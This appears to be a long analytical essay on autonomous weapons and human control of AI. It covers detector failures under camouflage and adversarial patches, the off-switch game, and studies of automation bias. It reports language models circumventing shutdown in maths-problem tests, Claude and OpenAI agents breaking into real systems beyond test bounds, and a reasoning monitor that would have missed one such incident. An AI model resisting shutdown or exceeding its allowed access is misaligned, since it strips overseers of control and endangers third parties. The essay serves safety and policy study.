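Enemies also create distribution shifts on purpose. In 2023 Russia began laying car tyres on the wings of its bombers. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) quotes Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as saying that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on top. Russia also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac, probably to draw weapons away from the real ones.

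Ordinary camouflage also makes detectors less accurate. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector to recognise 15 types of military vehicle. Its average precision fell from 86.6 to 56.8 when the vehicles carried foliage, netting or other camouflage. The photographs were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, so the vehicles were still easy to see, and the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The team then used an image generator to add camouflage to the training photographs. Retraining on these raised the score to 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss.

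Someone with access to a detector can also compute a printable pattern that lowers its scores. Physical tests of such patterns have had mixed results. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put one on a car roof and cut an aerial detector's score to between 20 and 34 percent of normal. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, detected no effect from their printed decals, although they could not rule out a success rate of up to 13.3 percent. At sea, *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) found that a hull pattern hid 18 to 23 percent of vessels from detectors the attacker had full knowledge of, and 5 to 8 percent from a detector the attacker had not used to design the pattern. The pattern never made a hostile vessel register as a harmless one,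 and comparing the detections with radar would expose the missing vessel. Tyres, nets and branches seem the more practical threat because they require no access to the software.

These tricks mostly protect military targets, but an army's response to them can endanger civilians. If the army lowers its detection threshold or retrains its weapons to attack anything that might be a tank under branches, a farm lorry under branches is at greater risk. Decoys can also draw fire towards whatever is next to them.

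### Decisions that engineers cannot explain

Engineers can inspect every weight in a classifier, but they cannot tell from those millions of numbers why it classified something as it did. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS*, many of the scientists at a symposium in May 2025 acknowledged that they did not yet fully understand how future autonomous weapons would make lethal decisions.

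Shrestha and colleagues ran into this problem while making their decals. In simulation, patterns limited to the colours of a real printer fooled some models more often than patterns with a standard range of digital colours. The team made eleven more patterns to test whether this was because printed colours are duller, and found that vivid colours worked just as well when the number of colours was the same. Among patterns that differed only in hue, the success rate ranged from 3.5 to 13.6 percent, for no obvious reason.

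These researchers could run the model as often as they liked, so a commander has much less chance than they did of guessing which detail of a battlefield will matter. Opacity makes distribution shift worse because engineers who do not know which features a classifier depends on cannot tell in advance whether snow, tyres or a new coat of paint will change its output.

### Learning after deployment

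A weapon that keeps adjusting its weights in the field gradually becomes different from the one engineers tested. New training can also damage old abilities. Liezenga and colleagues retrained the YOLO11 detector on civilian drone footage. Its score on military footage from the air rose from 13.3 to 18.8, but its score on footage from the ground fell from 26.7 to 10.6. They could measure the loss because they had labelled images of both kinds. In the field there may be nobody to supply correct labels. If a weapon hits a tractor, records it as a howitzer and trains on that record, it becomes more likely to repeat the mistake.

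### The same error rate in two places

A classifier with the same error rates can also be acceptable in one place and unacceptable in another. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 95 percent of combatants and wrongly flags 2 percent of civilians. In a village of 1,000 people, 20 of them combatants, it flags 19 combatants and about 20 civilians. Around a front-line position where 500 of 1,000 people are combatants, it flags 475 combatants and 10 civilians.

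If *p* is the proportion of combatants among the people present, the proportion of flagged people who are combatants is

0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)).

About 49 percent of the system's flags are correct in the village, compared with 98 percent at the front. To reach 98 percent in the village, engineers would have to cut the false positive rate from 2 percent to about 0.04 percent, a fiftyfold reduction.

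A commander might be able to justify using the software at the front, subject to the rules on proportionality and precautions. It is hard to see how anyone could justify using it in the village, where half of the flags are wrong. The example also favors the software by assuming that the error rates measured in tests hold in both places and by counting every combatant as a lawful target, although the law protects those who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

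The arithmetic helps explain why ship defences cause so little controversy. Almost everything they react to is a missile, so the equivalent of *p* is close to 1. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) reports that armies already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It adds that the limits on where armies may use them, and against which targets, are loosening. Moving such weapons into towns lowers *p*, even if the software stays the same.

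### Limits on operation

*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Kwik, 2022) links predictability (a word since dropped from the UN draft) to understanding the weapon and its surroundings and controlling the context of use. Of these, designers and commanders have the most power over the context. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) uses the term "boxed autonomy" for confining a system to set operational limits. Governments widely support the idea. *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) records that even Russia, which opposed the UN draft's wording on human control, listed limits on target types, duration, area and scale of use as ways to exercise control.

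Limiting the area a weapon searches and the time it flies reduces the number of civilians it is likely to flag wrongly. The expected number of false flags is the number of civilians it examines multiplied by its false-flag rate. At a rate of 2 percent, a search area containing 980 civilians produces about 20 false flags, and one containing 50 produces about one. A shorter flight also leaves less time for a bus to drive into the area. These limits are the most dependable available because they work even if the classifier is badly wrong. They fail if civilians are already inside the area, if jamming throws off the weapon's navigation, or if the commander's information is out of date. Human Rights Watch raised this last problem at the UN consultation, arguing that the value of preset limits depends on how far in advance they are set.

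**Target type.** Few civilian objects can be mistaken for warships or active radars, so limiting a weapon to these targets reduces the risk of misidentification. But the weapon still relies on a classifier to identify them, and a distribution shift can cause the classifier to fail. The limit also doesn't protect civilian objects near a target, such as a hospital next to a radar.

**Number of attacks.** A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage from a systematic error. If the software mistakes tractors for howitzers, a weapon capped at one attack destroys one tractor instead of thirty. The cap does not make any single attack more accurate. If a weapon in the village attacked three of the flagged people at random, it would hit at least one civilian nearly nine times out of ten. An army can also get around a cap on each weapon by launching more weapons, and drones that coordinate in a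 swarm are even harder to predict.

Designers can freeze learning by fixing the weights, so that the weapon stays the same as the one engineers tested, but the enemy can still adapt. Moore complained that if retraining takes six months, the enemy can replace the tyres with something else the next day and break the model again. For a weapon, frequent updates under supervision are a better answer than learning in flight, because people can test each new version before it carries explosives.

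**Confidence thresholds.** A higher confidence threshold prevents some false detections but can also cause a system to miss more real targets. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* found that detectors at a fixed threshold missed more than half of the targets in some tests, including tests on the kind of images used to train them. Under distribution shift, a classifier can also give a wrong answer a high score, so a threshold may not remove it. Ngu and colleagues instead used rules to discard suspicious detections, such as a pedestrian overlapping a vehicle. In their hardest test, this raised the share of detections that were correct from 16 to 54 percent, while the share of objects found fell only from 14 to 13 percent. Nearly half of the remaining detections were still wrong. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns against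 treating such outputs "as substitutes for legal assessment". That would be a mistake even with a perfect filter, because proportionality and precautions would still have to be assessed.

**Deactivation and self-destruction.** A switch-off command can stop a mistake in progress if the operator notices it, the radio link works and there is enough time. A timer that disables or destroys the weapon needs no link, and it can stop a munition from searching for targets after a ceasefire or remaining live in a field. It does not prevent attacks before it runs out. The mechanism can also fail, and a weapon that blows itself up needs a safe place to do so.

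### Testing

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes a US military directive that requires engineers to verify an autonomous weapon's hardware and software and test the system in realistic conditions before the military fields it. This can take many tests. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 3/*n*. To show with that confidence that a classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.04 percent of civilians, they would have to run it on about 7,500 civilians without it wrongly flagging any of them.

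The result would hold only for civilians and conditions like those in the test. The *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) therefore recommends using scenarios that include factors relevant to the law of war, and assessing systems in the context where they are meant to operate. For a munition that hunts radars, this would mean testing whether it can find a radar and what it does when a bus stops next to one.

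### Legal review and retraining

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state must not use a weapon that would be unlawful in all circumstances, and must restrict the use of one that would be unlawful only in some. Weapons that use learned classifiers will often be unlawful only in some circumstances, as the village and the front line illustrate, so a useful review should state where and against what a weapon may operate.

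Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that more than 170 states are parties to the protocol but fewer than 20 are known to carry out reviews. The United States and Israel carry out reviews without being parties, and the United States regards its reviews as policy, not as a duty under customary law. Some lawyers also derive a duty of review from the first article of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect and ensure respect for the law of war. Opinio Juris' *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) considers this a more natural basis for reviewing systems that change after fielding, because it is not limited to new weapons before their first use. National reviews are also the main way a state can show that its systems are lawful, because states have not agreed on a regime for verifying each other's military AI.

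Retraining a weapon can change the behaviour that reviewers expected when they approved it. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, the US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough discuss an enemy who puts tyres on tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. Soldiers would want to update the software within hours. Under Army rules, a modification that substantially changes a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects invalidates the original legal opinion. The updated weapon would still be intended for use against tanks, but its effects might be different.

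In the experiments described above, retraining did not always preserve a detector's earlier performance. Stein and colleagues retrained their detector on artificial camouflage, and its score on vehicles without camouflage barely changed, from 86.6 to 87.7. But YOLO11's score on footage from the ground fell by more than half after Liezenga and colleagues retrained it. Nobody could have known which result to expect without running the tests again. The safest rule would be to suspend the old legal opinion after any retraining until the weapon has passed its original tests again, along with new ones for whatever the update was meant to fix.

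McKee and Colclough think the Army's centralised reviews are too slow for this. They suggest that headquarters could approve a base system and let lawyers in the theatre of war review modifications to it. But Buchan points out that commanders and their legal advisers on the battlefield may lack the technical knowledge to judge an AI system, or may be unable to reach people who have it. Headquarters could reduce this problem by setting the tests and the highest acceptable rate of false flags in advance. A unit could then field an update that passed and send back one that failed. This would save time, but lawyers in the field would still have to notice when the fighting moved from the front line to a village, where the same passing score would no longer be good enough.

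## When it helps that people can stop or correct a learning system

Testers and lawyers do most of their work before anyone uses a system. Once it is running, the main protection left is that people can stop, overrule or change it. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts such correction without resisting. Corrigibility matters for weapons and also for software that runs an electricity grid, drives a car or moves money. Its value depends on how well people oversee the system, and a bad overseer can make the results worse.

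### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to one decision. A robot is considering an action worth some amount *U* to a human, where *U* is positive if the action would help her and negative if it would harm her. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for her, but it does not know *U*. She does know it, although she could not have written down all her preferences in advance. The robot moves first and has three options:

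1. It acts at once, bypassing her, and she gets *U*.
2. It switches itself off, and she gets 0.
3. It proposes the action and waits. She either lets it go ahead and gets *U*, or switches it off and gets 0.

Suppose the robot is a program that runs an electricity grid and is considering shutting down a line for repairs. For illustration, the repair is worth +10 with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 the line feeds a hospital and shutting it down is worth −200. Acting at once is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 on average. If the program switches itself off, the result is worth 0. If it waits for a rational engineer to decide, the engineer allows the harmless repair and blocks the harmful one, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = +9 on average.

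In general, waiting for a rational person is worth the average of *U* or 0, whichever is larger in each case. The robot's gain over its best alternative is

Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might help and might harm. This is true even of a confident robot. If the risk of cutting off the hospital were only 1 percent, acting at once would be worth 7.9, but waiting would be worth 9.9. The engineer's decision is like a free and perfectly reliable test, and having such a test can't make the expected result worse.

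A robot that is certain of its objective has no such reason to wait. Being switched off can only keep it from achieving that objective, so it does better by disabling the switch unless it expects the human to decide exactly as the objective requires. Uncertainty alone doesn't give a robot reason to wait. If the switch went off at random, the robot would learn nothing about *U*, and waiting would never be better than the better of the other two options.

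### Overseers who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the calculation to any pattern of human error. In the grid example, let *v* be the rate at which the engineer blocks good repairs and *b* the rate at which she passes bad ones. With a 10 percent risk of harm, waiting is then worth

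9(1 − *v*) − 20*b*.

The table compares a lax engineer, who blocks no good repairs but passes half of the bad ones, with a strict one, who blocks a quarter of the good repairs and passes a tenth of the bad ones.

| Risk of harm | Act alone | Never act | Perfect engineer | Lax engineer (*v* = 0, *b* = 0.5) | Strict engineer (*v* = 0.25, *b* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −11 | 0 | 9 | −1 | 4.8 |
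| 1% | 7.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 7.2 |

With the riskier program, having the lax engineer is much better than having no engineer, but the utility company would do even better not to use the program. With the safer program, the strict engineer makes things worse because the benefit lost from the good repairs she blocks outweighs the harm she prevents. Any engineer who blocked more than about a fifth of this program's good repairs would make things worse, even if she caught every bad one. Whether oversight helps therefore depends on the error rates of both the system and the overseer, so an overseer who suits one system may be wrong for another.

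Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled a human who makes mistakes, but mostly when little is at stake. A tired or rushed engineer may also make them when much is at stake. Their model also assumes that nothing is lost by asking. If waiting an hour for the engineer's reply meant losing more than 2 points, asking about the safer program would not be worthwhile, even if the engineer never made mistakes.

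### When the machine has information that the person lacks

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting some files. The user observes whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and the assistant observes whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Legacy code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer, and +5 on version 2.0.

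If the assistant always asks without saying which code it has, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which yields +1 on average. The average rises to +1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So even an assistant that acts in the user's interests, working for a perfectly rational user, sometimes does best by acting without asking her.

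The example depends on the assistant being unable to tell her which code it has. If it could, she would allow only the two matching combinations, and the average would rise to +2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a rational person can safely make every decision if the machine can pass on everything it has observed. But in some of their games, giving the human only some more information, or letting the machine send only a limited message, makes the machine's best policy less deferential. An approval button is therefore much more useful when the request includes the relevant facts, though a sensor feed from a power grid may contain far more than an engineer can take in.

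### Building a system that accepts correction

The game shows when a well-designed robot would have reason to defer, but not how to build one, and engineers do not train today's language models by giving them calibrated uncertainty about a human's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants is more willing to wait but produces less value, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also note that a robot with another way to learn what people want might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds Milli and colleagues' finding that if the human makes mistakes, a robot with a good model of her preferences can serve her better by sometimes disobeying.

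Researchers disagree about how hard it is to make capable systems accept shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the evidence. In one experiment, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. Telling the models to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 percent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that such results give little support to the claim that AI systems would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake, and that technical methods for preventing resistance considerably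 reduce performance.

He is right that little was at stake in those maths problems. But the experiment is still discouraging for anyone who wants a dependable off switch, because how reliably the switch worked depended on the wording of an instruction.

More capable systems make the problem harder. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a machine far more intelligent than people would stay correctable only if it valued accepting limits, if its construction made them impossible to evade, or if it lacked the ability to evade them. The last condition contradicts the assumption that the machine is far more intelligent than people, and nobody has demonstrated either of the others in a machine that capable.

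### Reasons to keep people in control

The off-switch game formalizes why uncertainty about goals makes it useful for people to be able to stop or correct a learning system. Engineers who fit a system to data cannot be sure they have captured what people care about, and being able to correct the system lets them fix what they missed.

Whether people can reverse a mistake also matters. Somebody can usually switch a system back on after a mistaken stop, though this causes some delay, but nobody can undo a death. This favours stopping when in doubt, provided that stopping is safe, which it may not be for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

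Human control also matters for legitimacy. Liu and Xu argue that society, not programmers alone, should decide how a self-driving car weighs its passengers against pedestrians. They would give people more authority over riskier tasks. Software could handle data entry alone, people would supervise moderately risky tasks, and people would make the final decision on the most dangerous ones. The argument from legitimacy would apply even to a machine that made fewer mistakes than people. But the person who can switch a machine off does not necessarily speak for society, so the argument supports control by people who are accountable to others for how they use it.

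On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, endorsed the strongest form of the principle, telling a parliamentary committee that countries should agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also warned that AI might soon improve itself "without human direction" (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants a "Manchester Compact", which would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). "Always"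 is too strong if it means that a person must be able to override every decision, as the toddler in the car illustrates. It is easier to defend if it means that some competent person or institution can always withdraw or change the system.

### Oversight that does not work

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some call for "meaningful" oversight. Green objects to all of them because people are bad at overseeing algorithms. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and were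 often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations of an algorithm's output can increase trust in it even when it is wrong. Training reduces but does not eliminate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Green also finds it odd that agencies buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

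Green also objects that the rules make bad systems easier to adopt and shift blame to frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

The lax engineer shows how this can happen. Compared with letting the riskier program act alone, she raises the result from −11 to −1, and her employer could truthfully say that oversight prevented a lot of harm. But if the company would not have bought the program without the promise of oversight, her presence lowers the result from 0 to −1. Even an overseer who starts out careful may become lax. A House of Lords Library briefing, drawing on the 2025 International AI Safety Report, describes a "passive" loss of control in which people stop exercising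 appropriate oversight.

Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before it starts. He does not want governments to drop human oversight and let the software decide. His critique covers human judgement at the moment of a particular decision, and it weakens the case for being able to shut a system down much less. His own proposal needs that ability, since an agency that finds its algorithm untrustworthy should stop using it.

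### The European Union's rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires both kinds of control. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable them, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and use a "stop" button or similar procedure to halt the system "in a safe state". Before anyone acts on an identification by a system that recognises people at a distance, two competent people must confirm it separately. Unfortunately, given what happened in Detroit, EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate for police and border control.

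The article does not cover weapons, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for "military, defence or national security purposes" (quoted in Verfassungsblog). It is also not yet in force for the systems it covers. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

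Asking for awareness of automation bias is a weak response to Green's evidence. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this requirement will be hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias. For example, a company can warn an official about the bias and still give her 300 cases a day. The stop requirement is more useful but incomplete. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the law professor Oren Perez objects that such rules rarely specify who may stop a system, what evidence justifies stopping it, what counts as a safe state, or who is accountable if nobody acts.

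### Stopping a system that nobody is watching

Perez used two language models to classify reports of harm involving AI. They classified about 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept as showing no sign that anybody had stopped the system. This probably exaggerates how rarely people intervene, because a harm prevented in time may never reach a database of incidents. Where a stop had been possible, people mostly lacked the technical means in cases involving physical harm or agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and the legal authority in cases of economic and social harm.

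A stop button also doesn't help if nobody knows there is something to stop. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which would have been long enough for someone to intervene. Anthropic found the first three incidents in July by searching old transcripts, but that search missed the fourth, which dated from January and came to light in August.

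Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight or sign of goals beyond the assigned task. The models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and they were willing to risk harm to complete the exercise. These cases are therefore closer to the overconfident robot, which gives too little weight to the possibility that continuing would be harmful, than to a machine disabling its off switch. Monitoring software can fail for a related reason. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which examines a model's written reasoning after the fact, would have missed the worst incident because that reasoning described the surroundings as simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably in later tests.

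Better isolation would have prevented these four incidents, as Anthropic says, but a system that needs the internet to do its job cannot run on a closed network. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. In July, according to Perez, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, whose defenders stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems but could not switch them off.

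### Autonomous cyber operations

States could also release such systems on purpose. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, define an autonomous cyber weapon as one that selects its own targets and actions within limits set by a state, without real-time human approval of each engagement. They score human control from 0 to 1 as a weighted average:

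The weighted sum gives the ability to override a weight of 0.30, understanding and predictability 0.25 each, and time to intervene and records for audit 0.10 each.

The required score rises with the probability that a target is civilian, from 0.875 when that probability is 85 percent to 0.98 for purely civilian targets such as hospitals. None of the eleven state operations examined reaches 0.875. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, scores 0.44, and the Volt Typhoon intrusions into American infrastructure score 0.66.

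The weights are illustrative, and an average is a poor way to measure control. Nayak and colleagues note that a weapon with 0.60 for override and perfect scores on everything else would score 0.88 overall and pass the lower threshold, although their standard for override is about 0.93. They recommend also checking each component separately. Those checks alone would be a better test than the average, because good records of an attack on a hospital's computers do not make up for being unable to call it off.

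### Who holds the switch

A system that obeys people is only as safe as the people it obeys. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had thwarted the first documented large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI (Smith, Fortune, 2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes other malicious operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Because the attackers were directing the software, making it more obedient to its users would have made matters worse. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions. It describes how to build a corrigible agent while guarding against misuse as an unsolved problem.

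Legitimate authorities can also misuse the power to stop a system, or at least use it on disputed grounds. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Perez recounts that the company could not sort users by nationality and so withdrew the models from everyone. The government pointed to a way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and already known, and restored full access on 1 July after adding a filter against it.

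Because people can abuse control over a system, designers have reason to separate the power to stop it from the power to redirect it. Someone who can only stop a program that runs a power grid can deprive a town of electricity, but cannot make the program do something new. Designers can therefore give more people the power to stop the system and reserve changes to its goals for a few who must agree on each change and record it. For example, anyone may press an escalator's stop button, even though a needless stop can injure riders, because waiting for permission could be worse. Aircraft passengers should not have such a button, because stopping the engines is more dangerous than almost anything they might want to prevent.

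## Whether human approval of machine-chosen targets is real control

In the off-switch game, the engineer's approval is valuable because she knows whether the power line feeds a hospital, which is information the program lacks. An officer who approves targets from a recommendation program has a similar job. If the officer knows only what the program displays, approval only formally authorizes and briefly delays a choice the software has in effect already made.

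Whether the officer controls the attack depends on what the officer would have done if the recommendation had been wrong. An officer who approves every entry on a list may still be in control, provided that the entries were sound and the officer would have noticed one that wasn't. If the officer would have approved anything, they are not in control, even when the program makes no mistakes.

### Too much trust and too little

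In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) describe two forms of automation bias: acting on a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) and failing to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. Both tendencies can kill civilians. An officer may bomb a clinic after trusting a program that lists it as a barracks, or after ignoring the program's warning that a barracks has become a clinic.

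Under time pressure, people tend to choose whichever answer takes the least effort. When they are reviewing a list of recommendations, the easiest answer is usually to agree. In a sudden crisis, a crew may instead go with its first impression because nobody has time to reconsider it.

After a program has been right two hundred times in a row, its users come to see checking as wasted effort. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving the software can therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch, including when one operator supervises many drones. Frequent false alarms make users less trusting. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) cite research showing that people distrust even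 a highly reliable system once it has failed.

The interface can push people toward approving a target or toward checking it. A ranked list with an "approve" button makes it easy to agree. Checking is easy when the screen opens with the latest photograph of the site and the operator has to say what it shows. An alarm that comes without reasons is easy to dismiss. But explanations can backfire, as Green pointed out, and Kahn and colleagues warn particularly about giving simplistic or mentally demanding ones to people who know little about AI.

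Officers keep approving wrong targets and rejecting valid ones because they get poor feedback. They may never hear that a target they approved was wrong, and they will rarely find out what was at a valid target they rejected.

### Experiments with aircraft silhouettes

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest military experiment on this question, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds in each of ten rounds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. They were told that the algorithm or analyst was either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The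 researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with a little more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as a beginner's mistake, in which slight knowledge of AI makes people overconfident about what it can do.

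The result is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. The study's main measure was whether people changed their answers, which is sensible when the advice is right. Participants also got only about 53 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to take advice from any source.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison they used the five easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against the picture.

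| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were correct | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all rounds counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, estimated for rounds in which the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch although the AI was right, as a share of all rounds counted | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The estimates in the third row are the most useful because they cover cases where the machine made a mistake. They also adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. Cadets followed the bad advice less than half as often as civilians did.

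Kahn and colleagues conclude from the last row that people ignore good advice far more often than they follow bad advice. The rate of ignoring good advice is probably inflated. If 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44 percent of them, there would be about 519 rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. In those rounds, a cadet who was right from the start and had nothing to change would count as averse to algorithms.

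The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. A careful officer should behave this way, but it is unclear whether West Point's teaching about AI produced the behaviour. Cadets knew more about AI than the civilians did, but neither AI background nor practice scores had a significant effect of its own in the statistical model. Selection, motivation or general military training could explain the difference just as well, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish the cause.

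### From the laboratory to the targeting cell

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a fair stand-in for the military because there was no reason to expect the two groups to identify aircraft differently. The cadets' results count against this, as does research outside the military. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Several of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when specialists did tasks from their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. Lay samples therefore probably exaggerate how often a trained officer would accept an obvious mistake.

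But mistakes in a targeting cell are rarely obvious. In the easier rounds of the aircraft task, the picture contained the answer, whereas an officer often gets a summary of records that other people compiled. The advice in the experiment was wrong half of the time, which keeps people more alert than a program with a good record does. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it could not reproduce fatigue in the tenth hour of a shift or pressure from a superior who wants a thousand targets by morning. It also tested only errors of commission. The experiments are good evidence that people differ in how well they handle bad advice, but 8.3 percent is not a reliable estimate of what happens in a war.

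### The *Vincennes* and the Patriots

In an older accident often cited in this debate, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. The US Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending.

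The fatal error was human, but "algorithm aversion" is a poor description of it, because misreading a number under stress is different from distrusting the machine that displayed it. The accident is better evidence that crews need clearer displays and more realistic drills than that they are too sceptical of computers.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn trace both accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. The machine made the initial mistake and people failed to stop it, but Horowitz and Kahn also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In a later paper, Kahn and colleagues say that if procedures tell soldiers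 to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation that wrote them. A better-trained crew following the same procedures might also have fired.

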